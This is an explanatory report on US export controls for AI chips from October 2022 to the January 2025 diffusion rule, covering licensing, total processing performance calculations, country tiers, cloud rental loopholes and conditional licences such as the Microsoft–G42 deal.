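# US chip export controls, the AI diffusion rule and frontier AI training abroad

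## How chip exports are controlled and why that bears on where AI is trained

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the chips that companies use to train the most capable AI models. Developers produce a model by training it, which means running an enormous number of calculations over text, images and other data. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised processors weeks or months. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls within the US Commerce Department, decides which of those processors may be exported, to which countries and to which buyers. Its rules strongly influence where large training runs can take place, though they set no standards for how models should be trained.

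Location matters to any government that wants to regulate frontier training directly. A country might require a licence for training runs above a certain size, or forbid them until the developer passes a safety review. A developer who finds the terms too strict can build or rent a data centre abroad, train the model there and bring back only the resulting computer files. This is offshore frontier training, the training of one of the most capable models outside the country whose rules are meant to govern it.

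A government that wants to limit AI training abroad can claim authority over training wherever it happens, but other states may not accept that claim and the government may be unable to enforce it. If it controls the supply of chips, it can also keep large numbers of them out of places where it does not want such training, without regulating the training itself. Few states have that option, but the United States has it to an unusual degree, partly because of the chip industry and partly because of how American export law works.

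### Why chips are a point of control

The usual reason for starting with hardware, given in Janet Egan's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), is that it is physical, unlike algorithms and know-how, and comes through a narrow, specialised supply chain. Egan contrasts this with the case of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model roughly matched OpenAI's o1 a little over four months after o1's release. Many people believe that DeepSeek drew on OpenAI's methods, either by training on o1's outputs or through talk at Silicon Valley parties, and customs checks can stop neither. Access to chips did hold the company back, however. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

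The supply of AI chips depends on a few companies. Nvidia, an American company, designs the H100, a standard processor for training large models. TSMC fabricates it in Taiwan, on machines from a small number of American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers. TSMC also makes chips for other designers, including AMD and Google. A government with power over a few of these companies can therefore control much of the supply.

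Clusters also become harder to hide as they grow. Nvidia rates an H100 at up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them draw up to 7 megawatts before cooling and other equipment, which is unremarkable for a commercial data centre. A cluster of 100,000 draws up to 70 megawatts for the chips alone, and its owner needs a grid connection and a cooling plant large enough to support it. Single chips are easier to smuggle because they are small and valuable, and Egan notes that smugglers have already carried them into China.

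The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has itself tied chip controls to AI training. Its diffusion rule of January 2025, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), was meant to regulate the worldwide spread of advanced models and large chip clusters. The rule never took practical effect, but BIS kept the aim. The stated purpose of its November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is to make it harder for companies headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5 (countries under a US arms embargo, including China) to train advanced models on American chips. Egan would go further and keep frontier training in the United States and its closest allies, while supplying smaller amounts of computing power to other partners.

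### Exports, reexports and transfers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. A transaction needs a licence only if BIS has jurisdiction over the item, making it "subject to the EAR", and another provision requires a licence for that transaction. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, which sets the limits of that jurisdiction, states that being subject to the EAR does not by itself create a need for a licence.

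Everything in the United States is subject to the EAR, as is everything of US origin, wherever it is. Foreign-made goods are also covered if controlled US content makes up more than 25 per cent of their value for most destinations, or more than 10 per cent for a few embargoed ones. For certain sensitive items, any amount of such content is enough. Published information and the results of fundamental research are not subject to the EAR, so a paper describing a better training method can be shared abroad freely even though exports of the chips needed to run it are restricted.

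Three kinds of event can then trigger a licence requirement. An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. A reexport is a shipment of an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within a single foreign country.

A shipment of chips can count as a reexport even if the chips never touch American soil. If TSMC finishes a batch of H100s in Taiwan, a contractor in Mexico builds them into servers, and a data centre company in Malaysia buys the servers, the shipments from Taiwan to Mexico and from Mexico to Malaysia are both reexports. A stop in Singapore on the way makes no difference, because BIS treats an item in transit as going to its final destination. If the Malaysian company later sells some of the servers to another company in Malaysia, it makes an in-country transfer. A change of end use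 also counts as a transfer, even if the chips stay in the same place under the same owner. BIS relied on this in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's law firm alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a data centre can now need a licence for chips it already has if it begins to supply large amounts of computing to companies from D:5 countries.

### How American rules reach chips made in Taiwan

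The H100s in that example come from a Taiwanese factory and may contain no American parts. The American contribution is in the design, software and some of the factory's machinery, which a test based on the value of American content doesn't count. BIS covers such items with the foreign direct product rule, which puts a foreign-made item under US export control because of the technology, software or equipment used to produce it.

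The foreign direct product rule is a set of rules, each for a different class of goods or buyers. The version for advanced computing covers a chip if it is the direct product of listed technology or software that is itself subject to the EAR. It also covers a chip made in a plant where a major piece of equipment is the direct product of listed US technology or software. This second test applies whatever the designer's nationality, so it covers a chip designed by a company with no American ties and made in a Taiwanese factory on American machines.

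A manufacturer could in principle avoid the controls by removing every such tool and program from its production lines, but BIS evidently thinks this is rare. According to the law firm Covington, BIS issued a warning in December 2024 about foreign-made chipmaking machines, which fall under a related rule. Sellers should treat even one integrated circuit in a machine of the relevant type as a sign that the related rule applies, because US-designed equipment and software are so common in chip production.

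Two further conditions are that the chip or server is of a listed type and that someone in the transaction has "knowledge" of where it is going, which under the EAR includes awareness of a high probability. The destination condition now excludes almost nothing, because it covers any location worldwide. BIS wrote that scope into the diffusion rule and, as Morrison Foerster points out, kept it in November 2026 while removing most of the rest of the rule. Suppliers can pass a certificate down the chain to tell buyers that an item is subject to the EAR, but BIS does not accept the certificate alone as sufficient due diligence by a buyer. BIS can also notify individual companies that particular foreign-made items are subject to the EAR and need a licence.

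In the diffusion rule, BIS extended the same reasoning from chips to models. It treated controlled chips as the plant and the weights of certain advanced models (the numbers that training produces) as the plant's product. A covered model that a French company trained in France on American-controlled chips would itself have been subject to the EAR. This came closer than anything else in the regulations to basing US jurisdiction on the act of training. BIS never enforced it, and deleted the classification for model weights in November 2026.

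### How a licence works

Once an item is subject to the EAR, an exporter looks up its classification on the Commerce Control List, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains. AI processors above set performance limits belong to entry 3A090, and servers containing them belong to 4A090. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) divided 3A090 into two paragraphs. The classification, destination, buyer and intended use together determine whether the seller needs a licence. Licence exceptions allow some shipments to go ahead without an application if the parties meet stated conditions.

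A license application for AI chips shows the government fairly precisely what the buyer wants. Under the instructions in force in August 2026, which the trade-regulation site CustomsMobile reproduces, the applicant attaches a purchase order and states the combined processing performance of all the chips. If BIS approves the application, it generally licenses no more than the quantity on the order.

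Whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grants a licence depends heavily on the review policy it has announced for that class of transaction. Under a presumption of approval, officials grant the licence unless they find a reason not to. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless the applicant can persuade them otherwise. Case-by-case review falls between the two. BIS can therefore open or close a market by changing the review policy, without changing the licence requirement. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, with conditions on supply to American customers, the recipient's security and third-party testing.

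Conditions of this kind give the US government influence over foreign data centres where it has no direct authority, because operators accept them to get the chips. BIS may also carry out checks abroad before it grants a licence and after the goods arrive, but its officials must take due care in another country's jurisdiction and respect local law as far as they can. An operator with a US licence must still obey the law of the country it works in.

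### What a rule can attach to

A licence requirement can depend on the item, its destination, where the receiving company is headquartered, or what the company will do with the item. A developer can avoid each type of requirement in a different way.

A rule about the item sets a limit on chip performance. A developer can stay below it by buying more, weaker chips, though this is more expensive and less efficient. A rule about destination covers shipments to named countries, and the obvious way around it is to put the data centre in another country. A Chinese company that cannot import chips into China might set up a subsidiary in a third country and train there.

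Controls based on headquarters are meant to cover a company's overseas operations. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026) traces the present requirement to 17 November 2023. The requirement applies to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, even when the company that takes delivery operates elsewhere. After BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, some in the industry were unsure whether this older requirement still applied. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that it did. Companies can get around the requirement by renting computing from an unrelated company or concealing who owns the buyer.

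The remaining type of control, on end use, applies when the seller knows that an item will serve a particular purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) added such a control for items used in supercomputers in China, and the November 2026 rule on remote access is of the same type. End-use controls are the most closely tied to AI training because they concern what the machines do, but they are also the hardest to apply. A customs form shows an item's classification and an address, but not what a customer will run on a server six months later, and the seller's duty extends only to what the seller knows or ought to suspect.

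BIS often combines these criteria in one rule. Any shipment to China of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, needs a licence because of the destination. How BIS reviews the application then depends on where the company is based. Covington reports a presumption of approval for companies with no headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, and a presumption of denial for the rest. Since November 2026, advanced chips bound for Malaysia have needed a licence unless the recipient has an American parent and the seller files the required reports, so two data centres on the same street can face different requirements.

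Export controls can also apply to people. In October 2022, alongside its controls on chips, BIS announced that certain activities of "US persons" in support of advanced chipmaking in China would need a licence. The term covers citizens, permanent residents and American companies, wherever they are. An American engineer may need a licence to service a machine in a Chinese chip plant even if no part of the machine is subject to the EAR. The rule rests on a state's authority over its own nationals, so it does not depend on American technology. A similar rule for frontier training could forbid an American researcher to take part in a project in Abu Dhabi, but a team with no Americans could carry on.

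These provisions place the duty to obtain a licence on whoever exports, reexports or transfers the hardware, or on the US person who provides support, and none of them requires a licence for a training run as such. A laboratory that lawfully holds 50,000 H100s abroad can ordinarily begin a much larger run than its last one without asking BIS, unless its licence forbids this or the new work is a change of end use that the rules cover. The export rules limit the stock of chips, and the size of the run has to be worked out from that.

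### From chips to training runs

The unit that BIS uses for chips is total processing performance, or TPP. The official definition is in a technical note to entry 3A090, and a notice that the customs firm Gomsa (2026) reposted gives it in full:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. Each computation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is the basic arithmetic step in a neural network. The factor of 2 is there because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS often equals the speed on the product's datasheet. Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. The total covers all the processing units on the chip.

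For the H100, take a peak of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, the rate without the shortcut that lets the chip skip zeros:

989 × 16 = 15,824, or about 15,800 TPP

Multiplying by bit length keeps a chip's total processing performance (TPP) roughly the same across number formats. Chips work faster on shorter numbers. An H100, for example, runs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so its TPP is almost the same for both. A cluster's TPP is the sum of its chips' TPPs, so 10,000 H100s have a TPP of about 158 million. Dividing any cluster's TPP by 15,800, the approximate TPP of one H100, gives its size in H100 equivalents.

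TPP leaves out memory speed and the connections between chips, both of which affect how much of a chip's peak performance a developer can use. The notice that Gomsa reposted accounts for memory speed in one group of chips, which it defines by a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second. An H100 fits the TPP range, but its memory is too slow for the group.

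The size of a training run is the total number of operations the developer performs:

training operations = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the theoretical peak that the cluster achieves in practice, after delays for moving data, waiting for other chips and recovering from faults. For 10,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation over 90 days, which is 7.78 million seconds, the result is:

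10,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (7.78 × 10^6) ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations

For scale, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its training passes 10^25 operations. When a rule gives a total in TPP but no number of chips, dividing that total by 16 and multiplying by 10^12 gives 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying by utilisation and time, as before, then gives the number of operations.

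The 40 per cent and the 90 days are working assumptions and do not appear in the EAR. The result changes in proportion to each.

| Assumption | Value used | Result for 10,000 H100s if it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 40% | 2.3 × 10^25 at 30%; 3.8 × 10^25 at 50% |
| Length of run | 90 days | 6.2 × 10^25 over 180 days |
| Number format | 16-bit | up to 6.2 × 10^25 if the whole run uses 8-bit numbers |
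| Share of chips on the run | all of them | 1.5 × 10^25 if half serve customers or other projects |

The method also assumes that the chips can work as one cluster. Ten thousand processors spread over twenty sites with slow links between them have the same total TPP as ten thousand at one site, but a developer would get lower utilisation from them on a single training run.

An export licence can fix the number of chips, but the developer decides how long to run them. The same 10,000 H100s perform about 1.2 × 10^26 operations in a year, four times as many as in 90 days. Developers have reasons not to wait that long, since better chips and methods arrive in the meantime and a rival may release first. A limit on chips therefore slows a training run, but estimating the run's maximum size also requires an assumption about how long the developer will wait.

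## October 2022 to December 2024: from a ban on sales to China to licences for dozens of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the first of the chip rules on 7 October 2022. It applied only to China, and BIS justified it on military grounds. China had announced that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030, and BIS wrote that China was already using advanced computing to speed up military planning, design weapons and monitor its own citizens. China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian research and the defence industry, made it hard for sellers to know what a chip would be used for. BIS therefore required a licence for every shipment of the most capable chips to China, whether the buyer was military or civilian, and announced a presumption of denial.

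### The limits of October 2022

The new entry 3A090 covered a chip only if its processing performance was 4,800 or more and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting traffic in both directions. At the time, BIS calculated processing performance as trillions of operations per second multiplied by bit length. The data-rate condition matters for training because slow links between chips lower a cluster's utilisation.

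Nvidia's A100, its leading data centre chip before the H100, only just met both conditions. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links carry exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links cut to 400 gigabytes per second. It followed this with the H800, a version of the H100 with links cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 kept the H100's score of about 15,800, more than three times the limit. Both chips could be sold in China without a licence under 3A090 because their links were too slow to meet the condition on link speed.

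The loss to a Chinese developer was modest. By the method in the previous section, 10,000 H800s have the same peak output as 10,000 H100s, and the H800's slower links reduce only utilisation. Engineers can recover some of the lost utilisation by dividing the work so that the chips communicate less.

BIS also controlled supercomputers, which it defined as systems capable of 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second, and a room about 65 feet square with a 10-foot ceiling has roughly that volume.) A seller who knew that certain chips or computers would go into such a machine in China needed a licence, and no licence exception was available. The control also covered chips outside 3A090, so in principle it could apply to A800s. An A100 peaks at 19.5 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so about 5,100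 of them reach 100 petaflops, which is a small cluster by the standards of frontier training. A year later, BIS asked whether ordinary commercial data centres would increasingly meet the definition, and how it might limit the control to machines that serve foreign governments.

BIS forecast 1,600 extra licence applications a year from the new chip requirements, but only five from the section containing the end-use controls on supercomputers and chip factories.

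BIS also began requiring licences for more foreign-made goods if one of 28 Chinese organisations was a party to the sale. The 28 were already on BIS's Entity List, a register of foreign parties to whom exports need a licence, and included seven national supercomputing centres and the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek.

### The revision of October 2023

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that some chips below its limits could train AI models nearly as well as the ones it had restricted. Its second rule took effect on 17 November 2023. The National Law Review, a legal news service, reported that the rule removed the interconnect condition. BIS told one commenter that it was keeping that condition, but the revised entry does not contain it. The A800 and H800 now needed a licence because of their processing performance alone. BIS also replaced its old measure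 with total processing performance (TPP), because companies had complained that "operations" had no agreed definition and that they could calculate the score in several ways.

Dropping the interconnect condition created a new problem. If performance per chip was all that mattered, a buyer could order a larger number of smaller chips and connect them. BIS dealt with this by adding a measure of how much performance a chip gets out of its silicon:

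performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

The area includes only the parts made with three-dimensional transistors. Under the revised entry, 3A090.a covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.

The A100, for example, has an area of 826 square millimetres, so its density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.0. If a manufacturer cut the design in half, each half would have a TPP of 2,496, well under 4,800. But each would also have half the area, so its density would still be about 6.0 and it would still need a licence. Without the density limit, two halves could have replaced one A100.

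A second paragraph, 3A090.b, covers weaker data centre chips: those with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. BIS thought that a developer with enough money could still train large systems on them. It let exporters send them to China under a licence exception if they notified BIS first and BIS did not object within 25 days. The fastest gaming chips qualified for the same exception. The law firm Baker McKenzie noted that BIS left certain other high-end gaming chips out of the entry.

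Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit within the new limits. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold. Its density of about 2.9 is also below the threshold of 3.2.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | In 3A090 under the 2022 rule? | In 3A090 under the 2023 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | yes | yes |
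| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | no | yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | yes | yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | no | yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | did not yet exist | no |

Nvidia gave up much more with the H20 than it had with the A800. The H20 has about 15 per cent of the H100's TPP, so a developer needs between six and seven of them to match one H100 on paper. By that measure, the 2023 limits forced Nvidia to give up processing power, which the 2022 limits had not done. BIS had refused to delay the 2022 rule by six months because Chinese buyers would have used the time to stockpile, but the same buyers then had about a year to buy A800s and later H800s before the 2023 limits.

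BIS also considered limiting the size of training runs through hardware design. It asked for proposals for chips that would work at full speed in groups of up to, say, 256, but could exchange no more than 1 gigabyte per second with anything outside the group in at least one direction. It would then exempt such products from the controls. Under the previous section's assumptions (40 per cent utilisation for 90 days), 256 H100s perform about 7.9 × 10^23 operations, less than a twelfth of the 10^25 at which the EU presumes high-impact capabilities. Because the connections between groups would be slow, a buyer with many groups could still have trouble using them for one frontier run.

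Companies and trade associations objected more broadly that controls imposed by one country would hand the market to foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones. BIS accepted that Chinese firms might try to fill the gap, but said it had chosen items that China needed and did not make for itself, and that it would adjust the controls if this changed.

### Chinese companies outside China, and the wider group of countries

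The 2022 rule applied to chips sent to China or transferred within it, so Chinese companies could still buy chips through foreign subsidiaries. By October 2023 BIS had seen reports it considered credible that Chinese companies were doing this and operating data centres abroad.

BIS responded with the headquarters test, which required a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The test made no exception for allied territory, so a Chinese cloud company building a data centre in Frankfurt needed the same permission as one building in Singapore, and could expect a refusal. BIS wrote that it wanted to stop these companies from setting up servers in other countries to keep training AI models.

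The requirement applied only if the seller knew who the buyer's parent was. BIS evidently saw the difficulty, since it asked for comments on how to define a company's headquarters and whether sellers could get the information to identify it.

The same rule extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to countries on any of three existing BIS lists: those of concern for national security (Country Group D:1), those of concern for missile technology (D:4) and those under a US arms embargo (D:5). Countries that also belonged to groups A:5 or A:6, which consist of closer partners, were exempt. Israel, for example, is on the missile technology list but was exempt as a member of A:6. That left more than forty countries and territories, including Vietnam, Kazakhstan, Egypt and Pakistan. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and the other Gulf monarchies were also covered, all because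 they were on the missile technology list.

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were on none of the three lists, so chips could go there without a licence unless the buyer had a parent in a D:5 country or Macau. This fits poorly with BIS's stated aim of closing routes by which chips reached China through third countries, "particularly those with AI commercial and research ties to the PRC", because Singapore is a major trading hub with close commercial links to China. BIS left out Singapore but covered Oman because it used lists it had drawn up for other purposes.

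BIS announced a presumption of approval for most of these countries, namely those outside D:5 other than Macau. It would presume denial only if the buyer had a parent in a D:5 country or Macau. An Emirati company could therefore expect to get its chips eventually, but it had to apply first, and BIS could attach conditions.

### Licences with conditions: approved data centres and G42

In 2024 the Gulf became the main region for which BIS had to decide those conditions. The Washington Institute, a think tank on Middle East policy, described rapidly growing demand for chips there, often from buyers with long-standing ties to China.

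One answer was to approve the operator of a data centre instead of each shipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had run a validated end user (VEU) programme for some years, covering China and India. In October 2024 it added a version for data centres, set out in *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). An approved operator could receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each delivery. The data centre version was open in countries where chips needed a licence, except those in country group D:5.

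In return, BIS required applicants to list their current and potential customers, describe their business with organisations on US sanctions and export control lists, and explain how much computing power each use would need. Applicants also had to report who could enter the building and who could log in, and show that the building contained no equipment from prohibited suppliers. The Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State reviewed each application together. They also considered whether the host government had given the United States assurances about the safe and secure use of the chips, which made it hard for a company to apply without that government's support.

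Approval came in a letter that set conditions for each case. BIS's examples included inspections by American officials, a bar on access for people working for organisations or countries of concern, and a promise not to supply such customers with computing power above a threshold, for which BIS published no figure. Operators had to report twice a year on their stock of chips, their customers and how they were using the computing power. They could not pass chips to another company in the same country.

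BIS would have learned more about training abroad from these reports than from any ordinary export licence. But the programme was voluntary and offered little to an operator in Malaysia, who could already buy the chips without getting a licence or telling BIS about its customers.

The agreement between Microsoft and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, was the first large case in which a chip licence carried conditions on a foreign AI company. In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, which would run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud. American officials had worried about G42's links with Chinese suppliers, and G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counts support for the partnership among the Biden administration's important steps in the Gulf.

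The chips themselves still needed a licence, because the Emirates were on the missile technology list. Axios reported in December 2024 that the US government had approved exports to a data centre that Microsoft would operate in the Emirates. Microsoft reportedly had to keep out staff from arms-embargoed countries and anyone on the Entity List. The law requires BIS to keep licensing information confidential unless releasing it is in the national interest, so the public knows the terms only from such reports.

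Microsoft, an American company, held the licence and was responsible to BIS for meeting its conditions. G42 accepted restrictions on its suppliers and on access to the computing it would use because it wanted American chips and a partnership with Microsoft. If G42 had been in Kuala Lumpur, there would have been no licence for BIS to attach the conditions to.

### December 2024: memory chips

In December 2024 BIS issued the last major chip rule of the period, which was again about China and added high-bandwidth memory to entry 3A090. An AI processor needs this memory close by because it continually reads the model's weights and intermediate results, and would otherwise sit idle. Chinese companies could design their own processors, but they depended on foreign suppliers for the memory, chiefly SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. BIS wanted to deny Chinese companies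 the memory they needed to build competitive AI chips at home.

The control applies to memory sold separately with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of the memory package. BIS noted that all the high-bandwidth memory then in production exceeded this limit. If the memory is already attached to a processor, as in an H100, the processor's own classification determines whether the product needs a licence. The foreign direct product provisions extended the rule to South Korean factories.

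At the same time, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) added 140 entries to the list, under China and other destinations. Neither measure changed where non-Chinese companies could build clusters outside China.

### Why renting chips was not an export

Chinese developers could still rent the H100s they were barred from buying. The headquarters test applied to the company that received the chips. If an independent Malaysian operator bought H100s and rented them by the hour to a developer in Shanghai, the chips stayed in Malaysia, and BIS did not regard the rental as an export.

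BIS had taken this position in January 2009, in reply to a company that asked how the rules applied to grid and cloud computing. The reply, quoted on the website Timewell, said that supplying computing capacity is not subject to the EAR because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The provider also did not have to ask about the customer's nationality. An exception covered services that the provider knew would help with missiles or with chemical or biological weapons, but it did not cover AI training in general.

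BIS also did not treat a cloud provider as the exporter when a customer produced controlled data on rented machines and sent it abroad. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes a 2011 opinion in which BIS used similar reasoning to conclude that cloud companies did not need export licences for foreign IT workers who could see customers' controlled data. According to Timewell, BIS again kept to its earlier view when it considered software that customers use online without downloading it (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2014).

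This reading fits the regulations' definition of an export, but it makes little sense for limiting AI training, because a developer needs the computing power, not the physical chip. Chinese developers rented chips abroad on a considerable scale.

BIS knew about the gap when it wrote the October 2023 rule. It listed access to foreign data centres among its concerns and asked cloud providers how they could tell that a customer was developing a large model, and what further rules might be needed. But it did not require a licence for such access. BSA, a software industry association, noted in its comments that BIS had historically held that a cloud service involves no export. BIS had still not closed the gap at the end of 2024.

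### The proposal to identify cloud customers

On 29 January 2024, BIS published *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule outside the EAR for monitoring the cloud business. It would have carried out two executive orders, one from January 2021 on foreign hackers' use of American cloud services and one from October 2023 on AI. The Department of Commerce said it wanted to stop foreign actors from using those services to harm American infrastructure, including by training large AI models.

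American cloud providers would have had to run customer identification programmes, much as banks do. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that providers and their foreign resellers would have had to collect and verify information about foreign customers. Providers would also have had to report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could be used for cyberattacks. Arnold & Porter (2024) pointed out that the draft went further and would have let the Secretary of Commerce prohibit cloud transactions with particular foreign persons or jurisdictions.

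How much training this covered depended on the meaning of "large AI model". Morrison Foerster warned in *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* that the definition could take in every sufficiently large model, since BIS had left the technical limits for the Secretary to set later. Under the interim definition in the 2023 executive order, a model counted if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster in one data centre with a peak of at least 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that peak at 16-bit precision takes about 101,000 H100s, which on the earlier assumptions would perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days. A foreign customer with 10,000 H100s would have fallen outside the interim definition even with a run of a year or more, because its cluster would have been too small.

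The comment period closed on 29 April 2024, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024), and BIS did not issue a final rule before the Biden administration left office. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order, the immediate basis for the reports on AI training, but the 2021 order remained in place. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still lists the rule as proposed and not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which is based on a copy of the draft collected in March 2025. BIS seems to have neither finished the rule nor formally withdrawn it.

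Even if the rule had taken effect, it would have closed only part of the gap. American providers would have had to report large training runs, but they could still have hosted them unless the Secretary intervened. The rule would not have applied to a Malaysian company that owned its chips and rented them out under its own name, because that company was not an American provider and did not resell an American provider's services.

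### Where a large cluster needed a licence at the end of 2024

By December 2024 the answer depended on the country and on the buyer's parent company.

| Location of the cluster | Buyer with no parent in D:5 or Macau | Buyer with a parent in D:5 or Macau |
|---|---|---|
| China, Macau and other D:5 countries | licence, presumption of denial | licence, presumption of denial |
| Gulf states, Vietnam, Kazakhstan and others in D:1 or D:4 | licence, presumption of approval | licence, presumption of denial |
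| Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand, India, Japan, most of Europe and others | no licence | licence, presumption of denial |

The table is for data centre chips in 3A090.a, such as the H100, and leaves out countries exempt through A:5 or A:6.

None of these rules capped the size of a cluster. A Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could import 100,000 H100s without applying to BIS. Under the earlier assumptions, it could use them for a training run of 3.1 × 10^26 operations or rent them to a Chinese developer for the same run. An Emirati company needed US approval for the same number, through either a licence or validated end user status. Southeast Asia was therefore the easier choice for a developer who mainly wanted to avoid American conditions.

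The rules were only one influence on where companies built. Drawing on dozens of interviews, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that the Gulf had become a particular focus of Washington's debate over AI exports because it had capital and energy to offer. Proposals to cap computing power by country and to control exports of AI models themselves were still pending in December 2024. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had promised a "new global approach to AI diffusion" before the administration left office in January.

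## January 2025: the diffusion rule's country tiers and the training runs they would have allowed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the diffusion rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Until then BIS had controlled advanced chips by destination and by the buyer's parent company, and had set no limit on how many chips any country could import. The rule extended the licence requirement to the whole world and limited how many chips most countries could import. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, and data centre operators had until 15 January 2026 to meet some of the security requirements, but BIS abandoned enforcement before the first deadline.

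### What BIS was trying to limit

BIS reasoned that a model's weights are much harder to reproduce than its architecture and code, which are often public or can be reverse-engineered by a competitor. A developer can get the weights only by running thousands of advanced chips for months. Leading developers had been increasing the computing power used to train their largest models several times over each year, and BIS expected them to keep building much larger clusters until the end of the decade. It concluded that it could regulate the worldwide spread of advanced models by controlling the chips that go into large clusters and the weights trained on them.

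BIS weighed three considerations in shaping the rule. Sending advanced models, or the means to make them, to any foreign country, even an ally, raises the risk of theft or diversion. But people outside the United States can benefit only if foreign companies have large numbers of chips or access to the models. American developers might also need large clusters abroad to keep their lead. BIS therefore allowed some frontier training abroad, but it wanted companies to build the largest clusters in countries with a comparatively low risk of diversion, and to store the most advanced American model weights abroad only under strict security.

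BIS also hoped that spreading each generation of models in stages would give officials time to study its risks, and developers time to work on safeguards, before the largest clusters and newest weights were everywhere. This was a safety argument for controlling where training happens, but the rule did not limit what developers in the United States or close allies could train.

### The worldwide licence requirement and the three tiers

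The new requirement covered data centre chips in 3A090.a, such as the H100, and servers containing them. The weaker chips in 3A090.b stayed under the 2023 country lists. BIS sorted the world into three groups, which lawyers and analysts soon called tiers, although the rule does not use the word.

Tier 1 consisted of the United States and 18 others: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. BIS wrote that these governments had measures against diversion and that companies there could be expected to use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests. In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Harithas (2025) notes that Tier 1 left out Greece, Portugal, Poland and the Baltic states, all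 NATO members. He infers that, besides an alliance, Washington wanted partners whose reexport controls matched its own.

Tier 3 covered Macau and the arms-embargoed countries in group D:5, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS would still presume denial of license applications for exports to buyers in those countries and to companies headquartered there but operating elsewhere.

According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, all other countries were in Tier 2. The tier ranged from Switzerland, Israel, Singapore and India to Yemen. The change was large for Malaysia and Singapore, where buyers with no Chinese parent company had previously needed no licence. For the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which had needed licences since 2023, the new element was the limit on quantity.

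A new licence exception let companies in Tier 1 countries import unlimited chips if their headquarters and ultimate parent were also in Tier 1, so an Emirati company building in France did not qualify. The owner of the chips had to sign a certificate once, and the exporter had to send it to BIS if the owner was receiving 253 million TPP or more in total (about 16,000 H100s).

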